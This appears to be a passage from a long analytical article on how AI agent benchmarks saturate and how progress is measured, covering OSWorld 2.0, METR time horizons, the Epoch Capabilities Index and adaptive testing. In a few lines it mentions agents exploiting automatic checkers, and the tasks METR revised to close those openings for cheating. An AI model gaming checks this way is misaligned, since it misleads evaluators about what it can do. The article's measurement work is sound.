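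Better judges are still imperfect. Xue and colleagues' WebJudge first lists a task's requirements and then selects the relevant screenshots. With GPT-4o, it scored Operator at 71.8%, about ten points higher than people did. With the reasoning model o4-mini, its scores differed from the human ones by 3.8 points on average.

Within Online-Mind2Web, the ranking of the two best agents depended on difficulty. Claude Computer Use 3.7 led Operator by 90.4% to 83.1% on easy tasks. Their overall scores imply that Operator led by about 53% to 43% on the other 217 tasks. In the Rasch model, a change in difficulty alone cannot reverse a ranking. The reversal is about 2.4 standard errors, so it may be real, and Operator's behaviour could explain it. Operator explored sites at length, took 2.6 times as many steps as a person on the tasks it completed, and went back to correct missing filters. Other agents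 tended to commit to one approach and get stuck.

Later scores on Online-Mind2Web are hard to compare with these. The October 2025 edition of *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports a best score of 42.3%, for GPT-5 in a harness called SeeAct, well below Operator's result from months earlier. A different harness, a different way of judging or changes to the websites could explain the gap. Website changes cannot explain the low scores at launch, though, because Xue's team had just removed tasks that no longer worked. On the leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 36.7% in SeeAct and slightly higher, 40.0%, in Browser Use, but the Browser Use runs cost more than six times as much.

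Copied websites can fail too. WebChoreArena leaves out WebArena's map site, partly because the site's searches had stopped returning results in April 2025. Agents tested on all of WebArena after that date may have faced tasks that only earlier agents could have completed.

### OSWorld-Verified and OSWorld 2.0

The original OSWorld has 369 tasks in desktop applications, and OSWorld-Verified is its corrected release. A typical task takes a person about two minutes. *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) replaced these with 108 tasks that take a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expenses claim. It reads the company's rules, matches receipts to bank charges, finds an employee number in an old report, and may have to change its plan when a new email arrives. Some tasks also require the agent to ask a simulated user for missing information.

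In the June 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.8 completed only 20.6% of the new tasks, though it had scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 18.2% of the new tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%. *OSWORLD 2.0* gives the leading agents' OSWorld-Verified scores only as a range, 79% to 83%.

The new benchmark shows how much these agents still cannot do, but it does not rank the leaders reliably. Opus 4.8 led GPT-5.5 by at most about 4.5 points on the old benchmark and leads by 7.6 on the new one, but with 108 tasks, 7.6 points is only 1.5 standard errors. In log-odds, the gap was at most 0.3 and is now 0.55, with a standard error of almost 0.4, which is too uncertain to tell whether anything other than difficulty changed. The new tasks are fewer and rather too hard for these agents, while the old ones were too easy. The new benchmark does separate the leaders from weaker agents: when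 each model could take only one action at a time, Opus 4.8 completed 18.5% of tasks and Kimi 2.6 completed 4.6%, a gap of more than three standard errors.

Strict grading also lowers the scores, because tasks average about 27 checkpoints and an agent must pass every one to complete a task. With partial credit, Opus 4.8 scores 54.8%, GPT-5.5 scores 49.5% and Opus 4.7 scores 48.9%. If the agents were making only occasional small mistakes, their partial scores would be much higher. An agent that passed each of 27 independent checkpoints 94% of the time would complete about a fifth of its tasks, as Opus 4.8 does, but its partial score would be 94%.

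The benchmark's designers also compared how hard the tasks were for people and for agents. They called a task easy for people if a skilled user would need less than 30 minutes, and hard if that user would need more than two hours. They called it easy for agents if five models' average partial score was above 0.7, and hard if it was below 0.3. Of the tasks that were hard for people, 76.3% were also hard for agents. But of the tasks that were easy for people, only 11.1% were easy for agents, and 44.4% were hard for them.

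Part of the reason is that some short tasks need quick reactions or careful looking. In a travel-booking task, a pop-up keeps moving across the screen. A person closes it easily, but an agent chooses where to click from a screenshot, and the button has moved by the time it clicks.

The figures somewhat overstate the mismatch. If the comparison covers all 108 tasks, the percentages imply that only nine were easy for people, so 11.1% is a single task. The threshold for "easy for agents" is also high, since even the best agent's average partial score is well below 0.7, and the five-model average includes weaker agents. Again assuming all 108 tasks are included, about 63% were hard for agents, so the 76.3% figure is only moderately higher than expected if human difficulty made no difference.

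### Contamination of the older tests

Contamination of the older tests could also make scores on the newer ones look low by comparison. WebArena's tasks have been public since 2023. If only some models had memorized them, WebArena's ranking of the models would be wrong as well.

Contamination is a poor explanation for the low scores on Online-Mind2Web. Three-quarters of its tasks come from the Mind2Web family, some of them rewritten, and the original Mind2Web has been public since 2023, so models have had about as much chance to see these tasks as the ones in WebVoyager. If newer models had memorized more WebArena answers, their scores on it should have risen, but the three models that Miyai's team compared had similar scores. This is weaker evidence, because the models could have memorized similar amounts. The new OSWorld tasks take people 48 times as long as the old ones, so a large fall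 in scores would be unsurprising even if no model had seen the old tasks.

Developers can also adapt a harness to an old benchmark even if the model has memorized nothing. ColorBrowserAgent uses 52 tips about how WebArena's sites work, which its developers wrote after studying its failures. The tips added 13.0 points on WebChoreArena and 7.2 on the WebArena-Lite subset. The gains in log-odds, 0.54 and 0.34, are too close for the samples to distinguish. Tips that mostly encoded solutions to WebArena's tasks should have helped less on WebChoreArena, so these seem to contain real knowledge of the sites. An agent on an unfamiliar site would not have such tips.

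Miyai's team also tested models on 70 new chores on real websites. GPT-4o completed 5.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 24.3% and GPT-5 31.4%, the same order as on WebChoreArena. The two stronger models scored lower than on the copied sites, but this doesn't show that they had benefited from knowing WebArena, because many real sites block agents. To measure contamination directly, researchers would need to run the same agents on the old tasks and on new ones that are equally hard. The tasks in all three successors are both new and harder, so comparing scores can't separate the two effects.

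## Human working time as a scale of difficulty

A success rate means little outside its own benchmark, as Claude Opus 4.8's very different scores on OSWorld-Verified and OSWorld 2.0 showed. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, instead measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. An agent's time horizon is the task length, in human expert working time, at which a fitted curve predicts the agent has a 50% chance of success. Because the unit is hours, METR can add harder tasks as models improve and still plot old and new models on one chart.

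### From timed experts to a 50% point

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has a result that a program can check. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can, with mostly the same instructions and tools as the agents. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If three people take 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the geometric mean is 60 minutes, while the ordinary average is 70. The geometric mean gives equal weight to taking twice as long and taking half as long, which suits a scale measured in doublings.

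People usually made about four attempts at each task, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable times and used an expert's figure instead.

METR then runs the agent six times on each task, within limits on time and tokens. Reviewers examine any runs that may have exploited the checker. The agent's speed doesn't count toward its horizon, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in a few minutes.

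The last step is to fit a logistic curve to the results. If t is the task's length in minutes and P is the agent's chance of success, then

ln(P / (1−P)) = α − β log₂ t

This is the logistic model from item response theory, with human time in place of a difficulty fitted to agents' results. The number α reflects the agent's overall ability, and β is the amount by which its log-odds of success fall each time the task length doubles. At P = 50% the left side is zero, and at P = 80% it is ln 4, so the two horizons that METR reports are

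H₅₀ = 2^(α/β) and H₈₀ = 2^((α − ln 4)/β)

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks at each of four lengths, once each.

| Task length | Tasks passed | Chance of success on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 9 of 10 | 91% |
| 1 hour | 7 of 10 | 68% |
| 4 hours | 3 of 10 | 32% |
| 16 hours | 1 of 10 | 9% |

The best-fitting curve has β = 0.76, so each doubling of task length roughly halves the odds of success. The predicted success rate is 50% for two-hour tasks and 80% for 34-minute tasks, and it reaches 99% only for tasks shorter than two minutes. METR does not report a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

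A model with a two-hour horizon can reliably complete some two-hour tasks and reliably fail others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. For 83% of model-task pairs, every run had the same result, compared with about 60% if the fitted curve gave the chance of success on every task. Many of the results must therefore depend on something other than task length.

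### Why the curve needs failures

Suppose a stronger agent passes all 40 tasks in the example, and its log-odds of success fall with task length at the same rate. A horizon of 16 hours is very unlikely, because the agent would then have only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing all ten of the longest tasks. Its chance of passing all 40 tasks would be 7% with a horizon of 64 hours, 54% with 256 hours, and 87% with 1,024 hours. A longer horizon always makes the results more probable, so the best fit is an infinite horizon, and the results give only a lower bound.

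When the agent fails only a few tasks, the estimate is finite but unstable, because a single result can halve it. If the agent fails one of the 16-hour tasks, the estimated horizon is about 155 hours. If it fails two, the estimate is about 77 hours.

*How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that with only 14 tasks in the range that mattered at the time, one or two extra successes would lengthen a model's time horizon significantly. Most of those tasks were cybersecurity exercises and machine-learning work, which developers have commercial reasons to train on.

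### How the first suites ran out

METR's original suite, from March 2025, had 170 tasks, of which 14 would take people an estimated eight hours or more. Time Horizon 1.1, which replaced it in January 2026, had 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly to fix confusing instructions, faulty scoring or openings for cheating. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest.

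The longer suite narrowed the margins of error. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the 95% interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The table shows the horizons in minutes, with their 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314 version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 (1106 version) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
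| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

The estimated horizons of older models fell and those of newer models rose, so measured progress became faster although the models were the same. For models released since 2023, the horizon's doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties. It also changed the harness, but this had less effect. On the original tasks, the new harness lowered GPT-4o's horizon from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 minutes to 164, both well within the margins of error.

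The intervals are too wide to rank neighbouring models. For example, those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 overlap heavily. But the chart clearly shows that both models are far ahead of GPT-4.

Models soon reached the top of the new suite as well. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative, but she did not take the 12-hour figure literally because the suite was nearly saturated. The interval extends much further above the estimate than below it, as expected when an agent fails few tasks. Its upper end is more than 12 times its lower end, a gap equal to nearly 16 months of progress at one doubling every 131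 days.

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current set of tasks. Those tasks took people up to about 30 hours, so measurements became unreliable well below the length of the longest tasks. A month earlier, Lee had written in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that the chart might soon be obsolete.

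### What long tasks cost

Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* notes that they are increasingly expensive to build and validate. Four successful attempts at a 15-minute task take an hour of expert time, while four at a 40-hour task take 160 hours, about a month's work for one person. Failed attempts take more time on top of that.

Long tasks are hard to invent and check. Joining short tasks together would be easier, but it would not measure the same thing. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share them out. A long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

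Testing the agents is also slow. An evaluation on the 2026 suite involved about 1,000 runs. In theory these could be finished in a day, but broken infrastructure, faulty tasks and checks for cheating usually made the work take at least one or two weeks.

METR could save money by asking experts to estimate how long a task would take instead of timing them doing it, as it did for 26 of the 31 longest tasks. Estimates extend the scale, but they make the hours depend on the experts' judgement at the long end, where the strongest models are.

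### The update of November 2026

METR published a new version of the chart on 20 November 2026, described by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update concerns abilities that could speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones.

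On tasks with a checkable answer, the length of task that models can finish, measured in human working time, continued to grow exponentially, doubling roughly every 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

These figures agree with the earlier ones. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in late 2025. Ten months of doubling every 3.6 months would raise that to about 37 hours by September 2026, when Astra was available. The check is coarse because "about a working week" could mean 30 hours or 50, but at this rate of growth that difference is less than three months of progress.

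Results were weaker on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems. Its researchers graded the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America, which cites an article in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

In the same report, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design can just reach the bar and still not be one METR would use. The grades suggest improvement either way, but they cannot be used to calculate a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

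Training may explain part of the gap. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its successes and failures, works best when a program can check the result, and it has brought large gains in coding and mathematics. Benchmark designers also want automatic checking, because it makes scoring cheap and consistent. The tasks easiest to put in a benchmark therefore tend to be the ones on which models improve fastest, and a suite made only of such tasks will overstate progress on other work.

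METR had already begun to use more varied tasks in its evaluation of Opus 5.5 before the model's release in September. METR (2026) tested the model on five tasks over ten working days. One was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The result of a speedrun is a time rather than a pass or a fail. Another task used a set of conceptual arguments that people had rated.

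### Whether longer tasks are harder for AI

In METR's curve, difficulty for an AI model rises by the same amount each time the human time doubles. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced log₂ t in the formula with f(log₂ t), where f can be any smoothly rising curve, and fitted the same f to all the models. In a fuller version, each task's difficulty can also be above or below the value that f predicts from its length.

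The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks that take a person longer are hardly any harder for a model. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

In an extreme case, difficulty might rise by only 0.1 units between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. If a model gained 0.1 units of ability, its time horizon could then grow fifteenfold, even though its chance of success on any single task would rise by at most 2.5 percentage points.

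The flat stretch affects the earlier part of the chart more than the recent part. On tasks left out of the fitting, the new method predicted results better than a straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from models of GPT-4's generation, which have horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the curved and straight versions are nearly identical.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the models' fitted abilities without converting them to minutes. After rescaling, the abilities matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). METR's chart therefore seems to track ability very well, even where its labels in minutes are misleading. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

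The objection is more serious for the future, because the relationship between human time and difficulty may change beyond 30 hours, and the November update relies on tasks in that range. If difficulty rises only slightly between day-long and month-long tasks, a small gain in ability will look large, while if it rises steeply, real progress will look like little or none. To find out which, METR would have to compare the new tasks' lengths with difficulties fitted to agents' results.

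In some kinds of work, human time is a poor guide to difficulty for AI, however long the task. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding of a low correlation between human time and AI success in video understanding. They also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found a weak relationship across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. OSWorld 2.0 also reports desktop tasks that were quick for people but hard for agents.

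### Errors in the human times

METR treats each task's human time as exact, although it is often based on a few attempts or an estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to see how much this matters. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the intervals around models' horizons by 14%. If the times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ, every horizon would be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

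METR averages only the successful human attempts, which can make a task look shorter than it is. If four people try a task and the two slowest give up, the average covers only the two fastest. Taking failures into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. But METR believes its times are probably too long in another respect, because the people it hires know less about the project than someone who works on it every day.

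The doubling time is much more secure, changing by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. Most of this stability follows from arithmetic. If every task really takes twice as long as METR's figure, every horizon doubles, but the ratio between any two models' horizons stays the same, and so does the doubling time.

An error that grows with task length would change the trend. Suppose the horizon appears to rise from 1 hour to 16 hours in 16 months, or one doubling every four months. If METR hired faster people for the hardest tasks, a typical expert might need 32 hours for what METR calls a 16-hour task. The true rise would then be five doublings, or one every 3.2 months. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias with the published data and asked METR for more data.

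### Choices that matter near the ceiling

The steepness of the fitted curve, β, has little effect on the horizon when an agent has many passes and failures on tasks both shorter and longer than the horizon, but it has a large effect when the agent passes most of the suite. For example, if an agent completes 80% of four-hour tasks and there are few longer ones, its 50% horizon is about 10 hours with β = 1 and about 27 hours with β = 0.5.

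METR's original method estimates the slope β separately for each agent. A variant that Alexander Barry developed for METR uses one β for all agents, so the estimate for an agent with few failures also uses data from agents with many. The variant predicted results on unseen tasks better than the original method on 11 of Nguyen and Fithian's 12 measures. It is probably the safer choice near the top of a suite, though it assumes that every agent's odds of success fall equally fast as tasks get longer. In March 2026, METR corrected its published horizons because of a mistake in regularization, the part of the fitting that keeps estimates from becoming extreme.

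The shape of the trend is also a choice. In METR's first paper, an exponential curve fitted the horizons of models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a fixed date. METR had seen no sign of a slowdown, so it did not adopt an S-shaped curve. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can greatly change the prediction of where it will level off. That is a good reason not to publish such a prediction, but it doesn't show that growth will continue.

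### Tasks that are mostly software

METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an agent can do a day of anyone's job. It compares its tasks to work given to a new hire or a freelancer, with clear instructions and a definite test of success. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of using an automatic checker. In other fields, METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

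OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on real tasks assigned by employees than on METR's original suite, according to Newsroom America. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the task lengths at which models succeed 80% of the time. The lengths Naam derived for METR's scale were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

Those ratios compare the companies' figures with predicted METR horizons, not measured ones. Naam predicted the horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and extended the trend to newer models. These predictions are at least as uncertain as the 80% horizon near the ceiling. The companies' tasks also depend on colleagues, existing code and unstated goals, which METR leaves out to make the test fair.

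Even a 33-fold gap would not affect the doubling time if it stayed constant. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If the gap keeps growing, METR's trend will be a poor forecast of when agents can take over real projects. But four months is only about one doubling on METR's chart, which is too short to establish a separate trend for real work.

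## Measuring progress once the top agents pass

METR extends its scale by paying people to do longer tasks. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, builds a long scale more cheaply from existing benchmark scores. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines old, easy benchmarks with new, hard ones, so scores on the index can keep rising after models reach the maximum score on any single benchmark.

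### Joining benchmarks into one scale

The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which applies the two-parameter model from item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. An AI model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty therefore scores 50% on it. The slope, which replaces a task's discrimination, is steep if a benchmark's tasks are about equally hard and shallow if their difficulty varies widely.

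No model has a score on every benchmark. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Models with scores on two benchmarks provide the link between them. In the example below, the old test has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

| Model | Score on the old test | Score on the new test | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not tested | 0 |
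| B | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| C | 95% | 50% | 3 |
| D | not tested | 73% | 4 |

The old test gives the abilities of A, B and C. C scores 50% on the new test, so that test's difficulty must equal C's ability, which is 3. B is one unit less able and scores 27%, which fits a slope of 1. D scores 73%, so its ability is 4. A and D are four units apart on this scale, even though they never took the same test. On the old test, D would score about 98%, close to C's score.

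Real scores link tests in the same way. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 mini, at medium effort, scored 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition-style maths problems, and 19% on the much harder FrontierMath.

### When few models took both tests

Suppose C had never taken the new test. B's 27% would then be the only link, and it fits a difficulty of 3 with a slope of 1 just as well as a difficulty of 4 with a slope of 0.5. D's ability would be 4 in the first case and 6 in the second, and we couldn't tell from the data which is right.

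A link through scores near the ceiling is also weak, because small differences in those scores change the ability estimates a lot. If C had scored 97% on the old test instead of 95%, its estimated ability would be 3.5, and D's would rise from 4 to about 5, even though D never took that test.

Ho and colleagues therefore left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. The current index, which uses 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, has a stricter rule. Epoch AI's *Methodology* requires a model to have at least four scores between 10% and 90%, after adjusting for each benchmark's real floor and ceiling. If all 41 benchmarks became saturated, the index could not include the newest models, because they would have no scores in that range. Combining benchmarks makes good use of existing hard tests, but people still need to build new ones.

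Difficulty is hardest to estimate for the hardest benchmarks, just as it is for the CWE-bench tasks that no agent completed. Ho and colleagues think they overestimated the difficulty of their newest benchmarks because few models had scored well on them.

Two versions of the same index can be impossible to compare when there are too few links between their data. Anthropic keeps its own version, with about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. According to *Epoch AI*, an outside page of notes on the organization, Anthropic's values are not directly comparable with the published ones because the internal and public data have so few links.

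### What the joined scale shows

The index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model relative to those two. It also indicates how long a benchmark is likely to stay useful. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4. Between 140 and 150 on the index, the expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near its difficulty better, but it stops being useful sooner as models improve. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes a gain of about 13 index points for ARC-AGI and about 35 for WeirdML.

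Epoch AI notes that when the index launched, 5 points roughly matched one doubling of METR's time horizon. At one doubling every 131 days, leading models would cross ARC-AGI's useful range in about 11 months and WeirdML's in two and a half years. The conversion is rough, but it suggests that a wide spread of difficulty can keep a benchmark useful for much longer.

On their original scale, which has smaller units, Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The result did not depend on a few benchmarks. When they recalculated the rate 100 times, dropping some benchmarks at random each time, the median was 0.54 and 95% of the rates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. Their ability estimates also explained 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), while single benchmarks with enough data typically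 explained 62%.

The scale is better for tracking the frontier over years than for ranking the models at the frontier. In late 2025, the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, equivalent to about four months of progress.

It also cannot yet reliably detect sudden acceleration. Ho and colleagues found that the rate of progress nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. But when they ran the same procedure on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. The 2024 finding is more believable because METR's horizons began growing faster at about the same time.

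*General capability*, a forum post, objects that the distances on such a scale come from modelling assumptions, as they do with IQ points. Ho and colleagues' checks give this some support. They replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it predicted scores just as well. The two shapes treat scores near the ceiling differently, so the data cannot determine exactly how far apart two models are if both score in the high nineties. The direction of the trend is much more reliable than the exact size of any one step.

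A single number also hides specialization. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a visual test of geography, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialized model can get a low value despite being very capable in its own field. The number depends on the choice of benchmarks too. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would count it twice without adding any new questions.

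### Choosing the most informative tasks

A saturated benchmark usually still contains some hard tasks, but they have little effect on the average score because there are hundreds of easy ones. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) borrowed a solution from school testing. They used the results of 102 language models to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of every question in six benchmarks. When a new model is tested, the program updates its estimate of the model's ability after each answer, then picks the unused question that gives the most information at that ability, so a model that keeps succeeding soon gets only hard questions. The test ends after a set number of questions.

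The team tried this on six models, each at 61 to 94 checkpoints during training. They checked how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that tests the same skill. With 10 questions per benchmark, the average error was 10.1 places for the adaptive test and 20.0 for questions picked at random. With 500 questions, the errors were 8.3 and 9.1, so the method helps most when there are few questions. On MMLU, it ranked models better and gave steadier scores than random sampling, with a fiftieth as many questions.

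The program also avoided most questions with wrong answer keys. A random set of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, compared with 0.01 for the adaptive set. Strong models are often marked wrong on mislabelled questions, so these questions have low discrimination and the program rarely picks them.

For saturated tests, the most important benefit of adaptive testing is that it can detect improvement that accuracy on easy questions misses. On HellaSwag, a set of questions about everyday situations, one model's accuracy on 500 random questions fluctuated around the same level during the last 30% of training, while its estimated ability on the adaptive test kept rising until the end.

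These were small models in training, far weaker than today's leading agents. The method cannot rank the difficulty of questions that none of the 102 models answered. A new model better than all 102 would quickly reach those questions, and the program would have no way to choose among them. Hofmann and colleagues recommend refitting the difficulties regularly with newer models. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the same procedure to tests of model safety, where this limit would matter just as much.

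Adaptive testing can be slow for agents because each run has to finish before the next task can be chosen. A run on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench takes 89 minutes, so 50 tasks in a row would take about three days, while a fixed set could run all at once.

### Smaller fixed sets for agents

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) proposes a simpler rule for agents, keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents completed. On seven benchmarks, this removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. It saved about $189 per agent on Online-Mind2Web and $10 on the airline tasks of τ-bench. The table compares how well the kept tasks and an equal number of random tasks reproduced the full benchmark's ranking.

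| Benchmark | All tasks | Tasks kept | Rank correlation | Random tasks, average | Random tasks, worst draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 39 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| GAIA | 165 | 82 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| τ-bench, airline | 50 | 28 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 15 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 95 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.54 |

On Terminal-Bench and GAIA, randomly chosen tasks did almost as well on average as those the rule picked. The rule mainly avoids the risk of drawing a random set that matches the full ranking poorly. The correlations are also somewhat inflated, because the full ranking includes the results on the kept tasks, so chance variation in those results affects both rankings.

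The rule fails when too few tasks have pass rates in the middle range. On an eighth benchmark, SciCode, only four of the 65 tasks did, and the correlation fell to 0.74.

The rule preserves rankings much better than scores. When Ndzomga used the smaller sets to predict agents' full scores, the predictions explained 90% of the variation in the easiest test but 65% for agents in an unfamiliar harness. A small set may therefore be enough to rank agents on a leaderboard, but it is a poor way to measure how much agents have improved over a year.

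A subset of mid-difficulty tasks is also not designed to separate the top agents, because a task that half of all earlier agents completed gives much less information about an agent far above average than about an average one. The hardest tasks are the most likely to separate the next generation, although Ndzomga describes them as mostly noise. That description is true for ranking the current field, where choosing only those tasks gave a correlation of 0.64. Ndzomga recommends running the full benchmark again after a large jump in ability, and either selecting new tasks or declaring the benchmark saturated.

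*Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (Duan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also uses records of what earlier agents did on each task, such as which files they opened and what they changed. With 10% of the tasks from four versions of SWE-bench, its method put about 94% of pairs of agents in the right order, and its predicted scores were off by 4.1 points on average. The ten best agents on SWE-bench Verified are within 3.6 points of each other, so this method also cannot rank the top agents, although it needs few tasks to rank the field as a whole.

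### Reading how models solved tasks they all passed

When two models complete the same task, their transcripts can still give some evidence of which is more capable. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, published in autumn 2026, tested how well this evidence predicts ability on harder tasks.

The team recreated saturation from past results. They grouped models by half-year of release and used seven or eight models from one half-year as references for eight from the next. The transcripts came from tasks that the three strongest reference models had all solved. The team used the remaining tasks only to measure each new model's true ability.

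A judge model then read pairs of correct transcripts for the same task and decided which came from the more capable model. It saw each pair in both orders, because judges can favour whichever text comes first. The team also had the judge compare reference models whose abilities they already knew, to measure how strongly its preferences reflected real differences in ability. They used that relationship to place each new model on the scale.

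The average squared error across 16 new models was 0.26. The baseline, which gave every new model the average ability of the reference models, had an error of 1.37. A typical miss was about 0.5 units of ability, compared with 1.2 for the baseline. Three other methods, including one that scored each transcript separately, had errors between 0.86 and 1.01. Comparing two solutions seems to be easier for a judge than grading one on its own.

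| Field | Error of the baseline | Error of paired judging |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 |
| Maths | 1.32 | 0.42 |
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 |

Only the improvements in coding and cybersecurity were statistically clear. The baseline was easy to beat because it assumed no progress from one half-year to the next. In coding, the average model gained about one unit of ability between late 2025 and early 2026, which alone adds about one to the baseline's squared error. A forecast that continued the trend would have been a fairer comparison, though the transcripts might help distinguish between models released in the same month, which a trend forecast could not do.

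Without the models' written reasoning, the judge's error was three to four times as high in coding, cybersecurity and science. Developers of the most advanced closed models often hide this reasoning. In a coding test of six such models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the judge beat the baseline on all six even without their reasoning.

The method failed badly in early 2025, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem at length before they answer, which the reference models from late 2024 did not do. In maths, the squared error was 0.24 for three new models without this kind of reasoning and 6.20 for five reasoning models. The judge underestimated all five reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units. On a task with a discrimination of 1, an underestimate of 2.5 units would turn a real success rate of 92% into a predicted rate of 50%. Hiding the reasoning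 text reduced the squared error by only about half.

In ordinary periods, the judge's errors did not grow as new models moved further beyond the references, but it could not handle models that worked in a new way. Transcripts can therefore help rank familiar kinds of models after a test has saturated, but they are least reliable after a breakthrough, when people most need to know how much models have improved.

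### Giving up part of the old recipe

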